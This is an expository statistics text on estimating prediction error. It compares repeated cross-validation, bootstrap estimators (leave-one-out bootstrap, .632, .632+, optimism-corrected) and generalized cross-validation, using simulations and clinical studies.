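The formula for repeated cross-validation also shows how much an analyst gains by repeating the procedure with new partitions. For the training average with 100 normal observations, the two parts of the variance are as follows.

| Folds | Sampling variance | Split noise, one partition | Total, one partition | Total, ten partitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
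| 2 | 0.02102 | 0.00178 | 0.02280 | 0.02120 |
| 5 | 0.02071 | 0.00024 | 0.02095 | 0.02073 |
| 10 | 0.02065 | 0.00009 | 0.02074 | 0.02066 |
| 100 | 0.02061 | 0 | 0.02061 | 0.02061 |

Repeating two-fold cross-validation ten times reduces its variance by 7%, but repeating ten-fold cross-validation ten times reduces it by only 0.4%. Even with unlimited repetition, two-fold cross-validation has a higher variance than leave-one-out, because each model is still fitted to 50 observations. In experiment 7, where the learner was unstable and the sample had only 20 cases, ten repetitions reduced the variance of five-fold cross-validation by 28%. Repetition therefore helps most with small samples, unstable learners and few folds.

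For the same number of fits, repeated hold-out is less efficient than cross-validation because random splits do not test every observation equally often. With ten random 90/10 splits, about 35% of the observations never appear in a test part, while others appear several times. If the training influence is negligible, O'Connell and Speiser's formula gives these ten splits a leading variance 1.9 times that of one run of ten-fold cross-validation. With 100 random splits, the leading variance is still 9% higher than that of the single ten-fold run.

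An analyst can also choose the partitions so that every pair of observations appears in the same fold the same number of times, which removes the split noise that comes from pairs. This takes at least $K(n-1)/(K-1)$ fits. For ten folds and 100 observations, that is 110 fits, compared with 100 for leave-one-out, so it is rarely worthwhile.

The spread of the results over repeated partitions measures only the split noise, so it is a poor guide to the uncertainty of the estimate. In the example, ten-fold estimates from different partitions of the same 100 observations would have a standard deviation of about 0.0095. The estimate's standard deviation over new samples is 0.144, about 15 times as large. *Optimal Hold-Out Size in Cross-Validation* (2025) compares simulations that draw new noise and a new partition each time with simulations that keep a single data set and redraw only the partition.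 The spread over partitions severely understated the true variance, especially when the test sets were small.

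## How do bootstrap estimators combine the two kinds of error?

Repeated five-fold cross-validation varied less than leave-one-out cross-validation for the one-nearest-neighbor rule, because it averages each case's loss over several neighbors. The leave-one-out bootstrap applies this kind of averaging to any learner, usually with about 50 fits. It overstates the error and the apparent error understates it, so in 1983 Efron proposed a weighted average of the two. Most later bootstrap estimators of prediction error are attempts to choose better weights or to correct the apparent error in another way.

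### Scoring each case with the models that missed it

Let $I_i^b$ be 1 if bootstrap sample $b$ lacks observation $i$ and 0 if it contains it, and let $L_i^b$ be the loss on that observation of the model fitted to sample $b$. In symbols, the leave-one-out bootstrap is

$$\hat E_i=\frac{\sum_b I_i^b L_i^b}{\sum_b I_i^b},\qquad \widehat{\mathrm{Err}}^{(1)}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\hat E_i.$$

With $B=50$, about 18 models score each observation.

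Under 0–1 loss, leave-one-out cross-validation gives each case a loss of 0 or 1, and a small change in one training observation can flip it. In the bootstrap version, the same change flips only some of the models' predictions, so $\hat E_i$ moves by a fraction. For the one-nearest-neighbor rule, the prediction for a held-out case comes from its nearest neighbor in about 63% of the bootstrap samples that omit the case, from the second nearest in 23%, from the third in 9%, and from a more distant neighbor in the rest. If the labels are coin flips, this averaging cuts the variance of one case's loss from 0.25 to about 0.12. In Efron and Tibshirani's experiment 8, which used random labels and 20 cases, the variance of the whole estimate fell by a similar factor, from $0.136^2=0.0185$ to $0.097^2=0.0094$. They expected little difference between the two methods when the predictions and the loss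 are smooth, as in least squares with squared error.

Efron's calculations show that the leave-one-out bootstrap behaves like fitting on closer to half of the data, although the number of distinct observations suggests 63.2%. Repeated observations make a bootstrap sample less informative than its distinct members would be with equal weights. For the rule that predicts the training average, the effective sample size is exactly half. An average of $m$ equally weighted observations has squared weights that sum to $1/m$. In a bootstrap sample of size $n$ drawn from the other $n-1$ observations, the squared weights sum to $2/n$ on average, the same as for $n/2$ observations. The leave-one-out bootstrap therefore has the same expectation as two-fold cross-validation for this rule.

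The match is looser when there are many inputs. In the regression example, which has one input for every five observations, the leave-one-out bootstrap has an expected value of about 1.53, according to a large-sample calculation. Fitting to half the data would give 1.67 in the same limit, and the true error is 1.25.

### Out-of-bag error

A random forest gives a closely related estimate, the out-of-bag error, without extra fitting. The forest grows many decision trees, each on its own bootstrap sample, and predicts by majority vote or by averaging. To compute the out-of-bag error, we predict each case using only the trees whose samples omitted it, then score that prediction. If 18 trees qualify for a case and 10 of them misclassify it, the out-of-bag loss is 1 because the majority is wrong, while the leave-one-out bootstrap loss is 10/18, or 0.56.

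The leave-one-out bootstrap estimates the error of a single tree, while the out-of-bag error estimates that of the forest. A bootstrap sample that lacks case $i$ is a bootstrap sample of the other $n-1$ cases. So with many trees, the out-of-bag error is nearly the leave-one-out cross-validation error of the forest, and it has little of the leave-one-out bootstrap's pessimistic bias.

The vote in the out-of-bag error also undoes the smoothing of the leave-one-out bootstrap. Jiang and Simon, in *A comparison of bootstrap methods and an adjusted bootstrap approach*, simulated studies of 20 patients and 800 genes that carried no information about the patient's class. For the one-nearest-neighbor rule, the standard deviation across simulated studies was 0.161 for the out-of-bag error, 0.184 for leave-one-out cross-validation, and 0.058 for the leave-one-out bootstrap. The true error was 0.50,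 but the out-of-bag error averaged 0.60 and the leave-one-out bootstrap 0.54. Half the patients were in each class, so leaving one out made that patient's class the minority among the rest, and the vote probably amplified this small imbalance.

### The .632 estimator

Efron derived the weights for his average by considering how far a test case lies from the training data. He measured distance by probability, so if 5% of the population lies closer to a new case than its nearest training case does, the distance is 0.05. With $n$ training cases, the chance that the distance exceeds $\Delta$ is $(1-\Delta)^n\approx e^{-n\Delta}$, so the average distance is about $1/n$. The apparent error is computed on the training cases themselves, which are at distance zero. The leave-one-out bootstrap tests each case on models trained on only about $0.632n$ distinct observations, so the average distance is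 about $1/(0.632n)$, which is farther than for a new case.

Now suppose that the expected loss rises in a straight line with distance, as $\nu+\beta\Delta$, where $\nu$ is the expected apparent error. Then

$$\mathrm{Err}=\nu+\frac{\beta}{n},\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\widehat{\mathrm{Err}}^{(1)}\big]=\nu+\frac{\beta}{0.632\,n}.$$

The true error therefore lies 63.2% of the way from the apparent error to the leave-one-out bootstrap, which gives the .632 estimator:

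$$\widehat{\mathrm{Err}}^{(.632)}=0.368\,\overline{\mathrm{err}}+0.632\,\widehat{\mathrm{Err}}^{(1)}.$$

Efron and Tibshirani call the argument "really quite rough". It assumes, among other things, that distance affects the error in the same way for bootstrap samples as for the original data. But another argument gives nearly the same weight for smooth learners. When a rule predicts the training average and the outcomes have variance $\sigma^2$, the expected apparent error is $\sigma^2(1-1/n)$, the expected error is $\sigma^2(1+1/n)$ and the expected leave-one-out bootstrap is $\sigma^2(1+2/n)$. The expected error is exactly two thirds of the way from the first value to the third, which is close to the weight of 0.632. With four observations from a population of variance 12, the three values are 9, 15 and 18, and the .632 estimator averages 14.7. In the regression example it averages about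 $0.368\times0.80+0.632\times1.53=1.26$, very near the true 1.25.

The estimator beat its competitors in Efron's 1983 experiments, none of which included a learner that fits its training data perfectly. Breiman, Friedman, Olshen and Stone pointed out the problem in 1984. Their example is the one-nearest-neighbor rule with coin-flip labels, whose apparent error is 0 and true error 0.50. The leave-one-out bootstrap correctly averages 0.50, but the .632 estimator averages

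$$0.368\times0+0.632\times0.50=0.316.$$

The straight line is wrong here because the error is 0 at distance zero and jumps to 0.50 at any positive distance. The apparent error therefore contains no information about the true error, but the .632 estimator still gives it 36.8% of the weight. Whenever a model reproduces its training outcomes, its apparent error is 0, so the .632 estimate is 0.632 times the leave-one-out bootstrap estimate.

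### The .632+ estimator

In 1997 Efron and Tibshirani replaced the fixed weight with one that rises as the learner overfits. They first need a measure of how badly the rule would do if the inputs and outcomes were unrelated. This no-information rate pairs every outcome with every prediction:

$$\hat\gamma=\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{j=1}^n L\big(y_i,\hat f_T(x_j)\big).$$

The formula works for any loss, and *Constructing Confidence Intervals for 'the' Generalization Error* (2024) gives it in this general form. For a yes-or-no outcome with 0–1 loss, let $\hat p$ be the share of outcomes equal to 1 and $\hat q$ the share of predictions equal to 1. Then

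$$\hat\gamma=\hat p(1-\hat q)+(1-\hat p)\hat q.$$

The relative overfitting rate places the leave-one-out bootstrap on a scale from the apparent error (0) to the no-information rate (1), and the weight follows from it:

$$\hat R=\frac{\widehat{\mathrm{Err}}^{(1)}-\overline{\mathrm{err}}}{\hat\gamma-\overline{\mathrm{err}}},\qquad \hat w=\frac{0.632}{1-0.368\,\hat R},$$

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Err}}^{(.632+)}=(1-\hat w)\,\overline{\mathrm{err}}+\hat w\,\widehat{\mathrm{Err}}^{(1)}.$$

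With no overfitting, $\hat R=0$ and the weight is 0.632. With $\hat R=1$, the weight is 1 and the apparent error drops out.

The formula for the weight comes from the same distance argument with a curve in place of the straight line. Suppose that the expected loss starts at $\nu$ and levels off at $\gamma$, as $\gamma-(\gamma-\nu)e^{-\beta\Delta}$. Averaging over the two distributions of distance, and writing $b=\beta/n$, gives

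$$\frac{\mathrm{Err}-\nu}{\gamma-\nu}=\frac{b}{1+b},\qquad R=\frac{b}{0.632+b}.$$

Solving the second equation for $b$ and substituting into the first gives $0.632R/(1-0.368R)$, which is $R$ times the weight above.

For example, suppose the apparent error is 0.10, the leave-one-out bootstrap error is 0.30 and the no-information rate is 0.50. Then $\hat R=0.5$ and $\hat w=0.775$, so the .632+ estimate is 0.255, compared with 0.226 for the .632 estimator. In the nearest-neighbor problem with random labels, the apparent error is 0, and the leave-one-out bootstrap error and the no-information rate are both 0.50. Then $\hat R=1$ and $\hat w=1$, so the .632+ estimate is 0.50, which is the true error rate.

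In real samples, the leave-one-out bootstrap and $\hat\gamma$ vary, so $\hat R$ can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Efron and Tibshirani therefore cap the leave-one-out bootstrap at $\hat\gamma$ and set $\hat R$ to 0 if either quantity is no larger than the apparent error. With random labels, a sample rarely has exactly equal classes, and the estimated no-information rate of the nearest-neighbor rule averages $0.5(1-1/n)$, slightly below 0.50. The cap then lowers the high estimates but leaves the low ones unchanged. In their simulations with random labels, the .632+ estimator averaged 0.413 with 14 cases and 0.439 with 20, compared with 0.310 and 0.320 for the .632 estimator.

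### The 24 experiments

Efron and Tibshirani compared the estimators in 24 experiments, all with 0–1 loss. The training sets had 14 to 100 cases, and the learners were linear and quadratic discriminant analysis, nearest-neighbor rules and classification trees. Nineteen experiments used simulated data. The other five used real data on vehicles, breast cancer and soybean diseases, with training sets small enough that more data would still have improved the rule. In seven experiments the inputs carried no information. Twelve experiments used 200 training sets each, and the other twelve used 50.

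Each bootstrap estimate used 50 bootstrap samples. Using 50 instead of an unlimited number contributed a standard deviation of about 0.02, compared with about 0.10 from the choice of training set, so more samples would have helped little.

The leave-one-out bootstrap had a smaller standard deviation than leave-one-out cross-validation in every experiment, with a median ratio of 0.79. That reduction is roughly equivalent to having 60% more data, since $1/0.79^2=1.6$. The bootstrap's average was higher than that of cross-validation, by 7% in the median experiment. The .632+ estimator had the lowest RMSE overall. The median ratio of its RMSE to that of leave-one-out cross-validation was 0.78 for the conditional error and 0.72 for the expected error.

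The four experiments with the one-nearest-neighbor rule show where the gain comes from. The table gives the RMSE against the conditional error.

| | 14 cases, informative inputs | 14 cases, random labels | 20 cases, informative inputs | 20 cases, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average true error | 0.293 | 0.500 | 0.418 | 0.500 |
| Leave-one-out cross-validation | 0.151 | 0.168 | 0.123 | 0.136 |
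| Five-fold, average of ten partitions | 0.133 | 0.138 | 0.110 | 0.117 |
| Leave-one-out bootstrap | 0.122 | 0.132 | 0.095 | 0.097 |
| .632 | 0.129 | 0.207 | 0.162 | 0.190 |
| .632+ | 0.120 | 0.128 | 0.099 | 0.092 |

Repeated five-fold cross-validation, which also takes 50 fits, closes part of the gap. The leave-one-out bootstrap closes almost all of the rest without any correction, and the .632+ estimator is hardly more accurate for this learner. The .632+ estimator improves on the leave-one-out bootstrap mainly for learners whose error still falls noticeably with more data.

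Part of the gain is an artifact of the cap. When the inputs are useless, the true error is 0.50, so cutting off every estimate above a value near 0.50 necessarily reduces the RMSE. Efron and Tibshirani note that this effect is particularly noticeable in the seven experiments with useless inputs, and that the reduction in RMSE is less dependable than the reduction in standard deviation. Leave-one-out cross-validation would also become more accurate with such a cap, but it would no longer be nearly unbiased. Efron and Tibshirani also tried more careful corrections for the bias of the leave-one-out bootstrap, but these lost about half of the reduction in variance.

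### The optimism-corrected bootstrap

Medical researchers who build prediction models mostly use a different bootstrap method, which the biostatistician Frank Harrell popularized. It estimates the optimism and removes it from the apparent performance. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, set out the procedure in steps that amount to the following:

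1. Fit the model to all the data and calculate its apparent performance.
2. Draw a bootstrap sample of the same size as the original data.
3. Build a model on the bootstrap sample, repeating every modeling step, including any selection of inputs.
4. Calculate this model's performance on its own bootstrap sample and on the original data.
5. Take the difference between the two as one estimate of the optimism.
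6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 many times and average the differences.
7. Remove the average optimism from the apparent performance in step 1.

The last step adds the optimism if the measure is a loss, and subtracts it if higher values are better, as with the AUC, which medical researchers often call the C-statistic.

Collins and colleagues recommend at least 500 bootstrap samples, although 200 were enough to estimate the optimism precisely in earlier work. They advise researchers to build the model on all the available data, because a random hold-out leaves too few patients for either building or testing it. They consider five-fold or ten-fold cross-validation, preferably repeated, often about as good as the bootstrap. They illustrate their advice with data on 20,207 trauma patients, fitting a logistic regression with four clinical predictors and ten useless ones to samples of between 200 and 10,000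 patients. A model fitted to all the patients had a C-statistic of 0.815. In small samples the apparent C-statistic ranged from 0.7 to nearly 1, and the bootstrap estimates were closer to 0.815 than the hold-out estimates.

The method's weakness is in step 4, because the original data include the observations used to fit the bootstrap model, about 63.2% of the total. This overlap does almost no harm for a rule as simple as the training average. With 100 observations and a variance of 1, the corrected estimate averages 1.0098, and the true error is 1.01. For the one-nearest-neighbor rule with random labels, however, the overlap makes the estimate far too low. Each bootstrap model has no error on its own sample. On the original data, it correctly classifies the roughly 63.2% of cases it was fitted on and misclassifies about half of the others, for an error of $0.368\times0.5=0.184$. Since the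 apparent error is 0, the corrected estimate is 0.184, while the true error is 0.50. In Efron and Tibshirani's experiments with random labels, this estimator averaged 0.172 and 0.180.

Least squares with many inputs lies between these extremes. The table compares the estimators for the regression example, using large-sample calculations, and for the nearest-neighbor rule with random labels.

| Estimator | Regression, one input per five observations | One nearest neighbor, random labels |
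|---|---|---|
| Apparent error | 0.80 | 0 |
| Optimism-corrected bootstrap | 1.19 | 0.18 |
| .632 | 1.26 | 0.32 |
| .632+ | 1.32 | 0.50 |
| Leave-one-out bootstrap | 1.53 | 0.50 |
| True error | 1.25 | 0.50 |

The optimism-corrected bootstrap estimates the regression model's optimism as 0.39, when it is actually 0.45. The .632+ figure for the regression assumes that the signal and the noise have the same variance. Unlike the other estimates, this one depends on the strength of the signal, because the no-information rate does. If the inputs were useless, the cap would lower the .632+ estimate to 1.20.

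### Small clinical samples and many predictors

Comparisons on clinical data have mostly used logistic regression. Smith, Seaman and colleagues (2014) found in *Correcting for Optimistic Prediction in Small Data Sets* that the bootstrap, repeated cross-validation and leave-pair-out cross-validation all gave unbiased C-statistics with similar absolute errors. A hold-out, a single run of cross-validation and leave-one-out cross-validation did worse.

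In *Re-evaluation of the comparative effectiveness of bootstrap-based optimism correction methods* (2021), Iba, Shinozaki and colleagues compared the three bootstrap corrections in 80 simulated scenarios based on a trial of treatments for heart attack. They built models in seven ways, including ordinary logistic regression, stepwise selection, ridge and the lasso. For each scenario, they simulated 2,000 data sets and drew 2,000 bootstrap samples from each. They calculated the true C-statistic from 500,000 further patients. They grouped the scenarios by the number of events, such as deaths, per candidate predictor.

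With ten or more events per predictor, the optimism-corrected, .632 and .632+ estimates performed well and about equally. With three or five events per predictor, and half of the patients having the event, the apparent C-statistic was 0.07 to 0.16 too high. For models with eight predictors, the optimism-corrected and .632 estimates were still 0.03 to 0.04 too high. A study with eight predictors and three events per predictor has only 48 patients. The .632+ estimate was nearly unbiased there, or about 0.01 too low, but its RMSE was no better. For ridge, the lasso and a mixture of the two, its RMSE was 0.07 to 0.10, compared with 0.05 to 0.08 for the other two methods. Its weight depends on $\hat R$, which is a noisy estimate in a small sample. These results cover one measure of performance and predictors modeled on a single trial.

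Adding bootstrap samples cannot remove such biases. Park and Lee (2026) prove this in *Single-fit inference for the realized prediction error of a logistic model* for unpenalized logistic regression with normal predictors, where the number of predictors grows in proportion to the sample size. They identify two causes. A bootstrap sample has fewer distinct patients, so the ratio of predictors to distinct patients rises by a factor of $1/0.632$, or 1.58. Repeated patients also count more than once when the model is scored on the bootstrap sample, but only once when it is scored on the original data. With few predictors relative to patients, these distortions vanish as the sample grows, but they remain when the ratio is fixed.

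When the signal is very weak, the optimism-corrected bootstrap leaves about 29% of the optimism in the AUC. With one nearly useless predictor for every 20 patients, half of whom have the event, Park and Lee's formula implies an apparent AUC of about 0.63 and a corrected one of about 0.54, although the true value is about 0.50. Such a study would have ten events per predictor, and Iba and colleagues found little bias at that number in simulations with informative predictors.

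The distortions are smaller for the squared error of the predicted probabilities. The bias of the optimism-corrected estimate was below 5% of the true error in the 38 of Park and Lee's 48 numerical settings where the bootstrap models exist in large samples. In the other ten settings, the predictors perfectly separate the events from the non-events in the bootstrap samples, so the refitted model has no finite coefficients and the method fails.

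### Flexible learners and thousands of inputs

The optimism-corrected bootstrap can overestimate a flexible model's performance even in an enormous sample. In *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data*, Coley, Liao and colleagues (2023) fitted a random forest to 9.6 million mental health visits, of which 2,318 preceded a suicide within 90 days. The optimism-corrected bootstrap, with 500 samples, gave an AUC of 0.88, and five-fold cross-validation gave 0.83. On 3.75 million later visits, the forest's AUC was 0.81, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.77 to 0.85. The patients changed somewhat between the two periods, which might explain a small drop, but not the gap between the two internal estimates, which came from the same visits and describe the same forest. The likely cause is again that each bootstrap forest is tested partly on visits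 it was fitted to.

Gene-expression studies have thousands of inputs and few patients. In *Prediction error estimation*, Molinaro, Simon and Pfeiffer (2005) repeated the gene selection inside every resampling step. Leave-one-out, five-fold and ten-fold cross-validation and the .632+ estimator had the lowest mean squared errors, but the .632+ estimator was quite biased in small samples with a strong signal.

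Jiang and Simon simulated two cases, one in which none of the 800 genes differed between the classes and one in which 2% did. For the full set of 20 patients and for each resample of them, they chose the ten genes that best separated the classes and fitted a simple linear classifier.

| Estimator | Average, no signal | Mean squared error | Average, signal | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
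| True error | 0.500 | | 0.184 | |
| Apparent error | 0.009 | 0.242 | 0.006 | 0.036 |
| Leave-one-out cross-validation | 0.527 | 0.043 | 0.206 | 0.019 |
| Leave-one-out bootstrap | 0.538 | 0.005 | 0.359 | 0.038 |
| .632 | 0.344 | 0.026 | 0.229 | 0.007 |
| .632+ | 0.516 | 0.003 | 0.318 | 0.027 |

Without a signal, the .632+ estimator is the best and the .632 estimator is much too low, but the ranking reverses when there is a signal. The leave-one-out bootstrap error is then nearly twice the true error, because samples with so few distinct patients often lead to the wrong genes. Choosing ten genes out of 800 also brings the apparent error close to 0, whether or not the genes matter. The relative overfitting rate is therefore high, about 0.7 for the averages in the table, and the .632+ estimator puts a weight of about 0.86 on the leave-one-out bootstrap error. The fixed weight of the .632 estimator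 happens to suit this case.

Jiang and Simon propose extrapolating along the learning curve instead of using the apparent error. Their adjusted bootstrap leaves out one patient at a time and draws bootstrap samples from the rest, in several sizes from $0.75n$ to $10n$. A sample of size $2n$ contains about 86.5% of the distinct patients, and one of size $10n$ contains nearly all of them. They fit the curve $am^{-\alpha}+b$ to the resulting errors, where $m$ is the expected number of distinct patients, and use its value at $m=n$ as the estimate. This estimate averaged 0.534 (mean squared error 0.018) without a signal and 0.237 (mean squared error 0.016) with one.

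They also drew small samples from data on 240 lymphoma patients and used the remaining patients to measure the true error. With samples of 14 patients, the leave-one-out bootstrap overestimated the error by 64%, the .632+ estimator by 51% and the adjusted bootstrap by 20%. With samples of 20, the figures were 55%, 33% and 14%.

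## When is the apparent error as accurate as a resampling estimate?

The .632 estimator has a lower variance in exchange for some bias. The apparent error is an extreme case of the same trade, since it varies little but its bias is uncorrected. The RMSE includes both bias and variance, so it can show when the apparent error is accurate enough.

### From one input to fifty

In the regression example, the apparent error is the sum of squared residuals divided by $n$. With normal noise of variance 1, that sum has a chi-squared distribution with $n-p$ degrees of freedom, so the apparent error has mean $1-p/n$ and variance $2(n-p)/n^2$. With 100 observations and 20 inputs, its mean is 0.8, which is 0.453 below the expected error of 1.253, and its standard deviation is 0.126. Its RMSE is therefore $\sqrt{0.453^2+0.126^2}=0.47$.

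Generalized cross-validation, introduced by Craven and Wahba in 1979, divides the apparent error by $(1-p/n)^2$, which is 0.64 here. It uses the average leverage in place of each case's own, which makes the result independent of the coordinate system used for the outcomes and, as *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) notes, easier to analyze. When the model is right, its average is slightly lower than that of leave-one-out. In the example, its bias is −0.003 and its standard deviation is $0.126/0.64=0.198$, so its RMSE is 0.20, less than half that of the apparent error.

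With fewer inputs the advantage disappears. The table gives exact values for 100 observations and a noise variance of 1.

| Inputs | Expected error | Bias of apparent error | RMSE of apparent error | RMSE of generalized cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.010 | −0.020 | 0.142 | 0.144 |
| 2 | 1.021 | −0.041 | 0.146 | 0.146 |
| 5 | 1.053 | −0.103 | 0.172 | 0.153 |
| 10 | 1.112 | −0.212 | 0.251 | 0.166 |
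| 20 | 1.253 | −0.453 | 0.471 | 0.198 |
| 50 | 2.020 | −1.520 | 1.524 | 0.401 |

The tie at two inputs holds at other sample sizes too. Expanding both mean squared errors in powers of $1/n$ gives

$$\mathrm{MSE}(\overline{\mathrm{err}})\approx\frac2n+\frac{4p^2-2p}{n^2},\qquad \mathrm{MSE}(\mathrm{GCV})\approx\frac2n+\frac{6p}{n^2}.$$

The term $4p^2/n^2$ is the squared bias of the apparent error. The correction removes this bias but adds $8p/n^2$ to the variance, so the two expressions are equal when $p=2$, for any $n$.

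With more than two inputs the correction always helps, but in a large sample it may help very little. The bias of the apparent error is about $2p/n$ and its standard deviation is about $\sqrt{2/n}$. The bias is less than half the standard deviation when $p$ is below $\sqrt{n/8}$, which is about 3 inputs for 100 observations and 35 for 10,000. With 10,000 observations and 20 inputs, the RMSE is 0.0147 for the apparent error and 0.0142 for the corrected one. With 200 inputs, or one for every 50 observations, the RMSEs are 0.043 and 0.015. The apparent error is therefore nearly as accurate as the corrected one only when the number of inputs is small compared with the square root of the sample size, not just with the sample size itself.

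### Why removing the bias adds variance

The correction in generalized cross-validation is a multiple of the apparent error, $0.5625\,\overline{\mathrm{err}}$ in the example. If the noise in a sample happens to be small, the residuals and the correction are small too. A sample with an apparent error of 0.70 gets a corrected estimate of 1.09, and one with 0.90 gets 1.41, so the correction widens the gap between them from 0.20 to 0.31.

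An analyst who knew the noise variance could add the average optimism, 0.453, to every sample's apparent error. This would remove the bias without adding variance, and the RMSE would be 0.126. Generalized cross-validation has a higher RMSE because it estimates the noise variance from the same residuals that give the apparent error. Resampling methods have a similar disadvantage, because they also estimate the size of the correction from the sample.

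### Five experiments with 14 or 20 cases

In 1983 Efron compared the estimators in five small simulated classification problems, each with two classes. Four used Fisher's linear discriminant, which separates the classes with a linear boundary, on two or five inputs. The fifth, taken from Gail Gong's doctoral thesis, used logistic regression with forward stepwise selection among four inputs. The first four had 100 trials each and the fifth had 171. Cross-validation here means leave-one-out. The table gives the mean squared error of each estimate against the conditional error. The last column is for the apparent error plus the average optimism, which an analyst would not know in practice.

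| Problem | Average optimism | Apparent error | Cross-validation | .632 | Known average optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 inputs, 14 cases | 0.096 | 0.0221 | 0.0206 | 0.0138 | 0.0129 |
| 2 inputs, 20 cases | 0.059 | 0.0134 | 0.0148 | 0.0095 | 0.0099 |
| 5 inputs, 14 cases | 0.184 | 0.0432 | 0.0216 | 0.0126 | 0.0099 |
| 5 inputs, 20 cases | 0.130 | 0.0249 | 0.0126 | 0.0094 | 0.0080 |
| Stepwise selection, 20 cases | 0.098 | 0.0184 | 0.0280 | 0.0097 | 0.0088 |

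Compared with the apparent error, cross-validation halved the mean squared error in the problems with five inputs, hardly changed it with two inputs and 14 cases, and increased it with two inputs and 20 cases and in the stepwise problem. With two inputs and 20 cases, correcting the apparent error removes a squared bias of $0.059^2=0.0035$, but the cross-validated correction has a variance of $0.070^2=0.0049$. In the stepwise problem, the squared bias is 0.0096 and the variance of the correction is 0.0144. The correction there also tended to be large when the actual optimism was small, which added another 0.0047. Stepwise selection probably makes cross-validation less accurate because leaving out one case can change which inputs the procedure keeps. With five inputs and 14 cases, the apparent error averaged about 0.07 and the true error about 0.25, so almost any correction would have improved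 the estimate.

An average of 100 squared errors is uncertain by roughly 10% to 15%, so the reversal with two inputs and 20 cases could be chance. The reversal in the stepwise problem is harder to attribute to chance, since cross-validation's mean squared error was 52% higher than the apparent error's. The .632 estimator beat both the apparent error and cross-validation in every problem. Its correction had about half the standard deviation of cross-validation's correction or less, and was nearly uncorrelated with the actual optimism.

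Efron also scaled the five problems up to 100 cases. He measured each estimator on a scale from 0%, for the analyst who knows the average optimism, to 100%, for the apparent error. The other estimators all fell between 0% and 40%, with cross-validation and the ordinary bootstrap still noticeably the worst. So cross-validation beat the apparent error at that size, but the possible improvement was smaller, because the whole scale spans only the squared average optimism. If optimism is inversely proportional to the sample size, its average falls from 0.059 at 20 cases to about 0.012 at 100.

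Averaging over many splits, which leave-one-out does not allow, can remove some of cross-validation's variance. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) studies repeated random splits that each hold out a fifth of the data. It expresses the benefit as a sample gain, which is how many times larger a single test set would have to be to give an equally precise estimate. In the paper's simulations, the gain after 200 splits was about 5 for ridge regression and 15 for random features, a model that fits a linear regression to many random transformations of the inputs. On medical images and language tasks, the gain reached about 11 after 20 splits.

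Testing every observation would by itself produce a gain of at most 5, because each split tests a fifth of the data. The larger gains probably come from scoring each observation with many different fits, as in the leave-one-out bootstrap. Eve and colleagues measure precision around the average true error of the models fitted in the splits, so the gain does not reflect how much those models vary from one training set to another.

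### Corrections that trust a model

The model-based corrections derived earlier, such as $C_p$, avoid refitting and vary much less than cross-validated corrections. In a 1986 experiment, Efron fitted a logistic regression to each of 100 training sets of 20 cases, where each case had two inputs and a yes-or-no outcome. The true error averaged 0.342 and the apparent error 0.254, so the average optimism was 0.088. Efron's model-based formula and leave-one-out cross-validation both estimated this optimism with almost no bias, but the leave-one-out estimate had a standard deviation more than four times as large as the formula's.

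The true error exceeded the apparent error in 80% of the trials and exceeded the apparent error plus the model-based correction in 54%. The correction also reduced the estimate's standard deviation relative to its mean from 0.37 to 0.30. Efron called cross-validation "hopelessly inefficient" for estimating the average optimism, but less bad for estimating the error itself. The model-based correction loses some of its advantage in estimating the error because it tends to be largest when the actual optimism is smallest, while the cross-validated correction was almost uncorrelated with the actual optimism.

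This comparison somewhat favors the formula, because the formula estimates the in-sample error while cross-validation estimates the error for new inputs. These two targets differed by only about 0.005 in the logistic experiment, but by far more in a least-squares experiment from the same paper, in which Efron fitted a straight line to 20 points in each of 20 trials. The table gives the mean squared error of several estimates against each target.

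| Estimate | Against the in-sample error | Against the error at new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent error | 0.31 | 2.09 |
| $C_p$ | 0.35 | 1.71 |
| Generalized cross-validation | 0.54 | 1.38 |
| Leave-one-out cross-validation | 1.60 | 1.47 |
| Optimism-corrected bootstrap | 0.92 | 1.33 |

The apparent error was the best estimate of the in-sample error and the worst estimate of the error at new inputs. Efron notes that mean squared error favors estimates with a downward bias. When the spread of an estimate grows with its size, estimates that are too low also vary less. Twenty trials are too few to rank estimators with similar results, but the apparent error's change from first to last place is large.

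In 2004 Efron explained why model-based corrections vary less than cross-validation's. Zhang (2004) sets out the argument in *Comment*, a published response to Efron's article, by taking one case at a time and keeping all the other outcomes fixed. Cross-validation's correction for case $i$ is the case's held-out loss minus its training loss, which depends on the single outcome observed for that case. If we redraw that outcome many times from a model, refitting each time, the average of the corrections is approximately the covariance penalty, the term that the optimism formula adds to the apparent error. Averaging removes the noise that came from the single observed outcome.

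In least squares, let $h$ be the leverage of a case and $d$ the difference between its outcome and the prediction made without it. The held-out loss is $d^2$ and the training loss is $(1-h)^2d^2$, so cross-validation corrects the training loss by adding $(2h-h^2)d^2$. If the outcome is redrawn from a distribution centered on the prediction made without the case, with variance $\sigma^2$, this correction averages $(2h-h^2)\sigma^2$. The covariance penalty is $2h\sigma^2$. At a leverage of 0.2, the average correction is $0.36\sigma^2$ and the penalty is $0.40\sigma^2$. With normal noise, the correction for a single redrawn outcome at this leverage has a standard deviation of $0.51\sigma^2$, while the penalty is constant if the analyst knows $\sigma^2$.

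The averaging requires a model from which to redraw the outcomes. In his reply to the comments, Efron wrote that covariance penalties have better estimation properties "at the expense of increased assumptions". Zhang had two reservations about the result itself. First, the difference in variance is unsurprising because the penalty estimates a fixed number, the average optimism, while cross-validation's correction follows a random one. Second, the result compares the corrections, but an analyst cares about the final estimates of prediction error.

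In a simulation printed beside Zhang's comment, the analyst chose among regression models by AIC and estimated the penalty with a parametric bootstrap, which simulates new outcomes from a fitted model. In the least favorable setting, the estimated error was too low by 21.0 on average, with a mean squared error of 877, compared with 4.1 and 473 for a method that needs no simulation model. In the most favorable setting, the parametric bootstrap did slightly better, with a mean squared error of 587 against 604. The difference between the methods depended on how closely the simulation model matched the truth.

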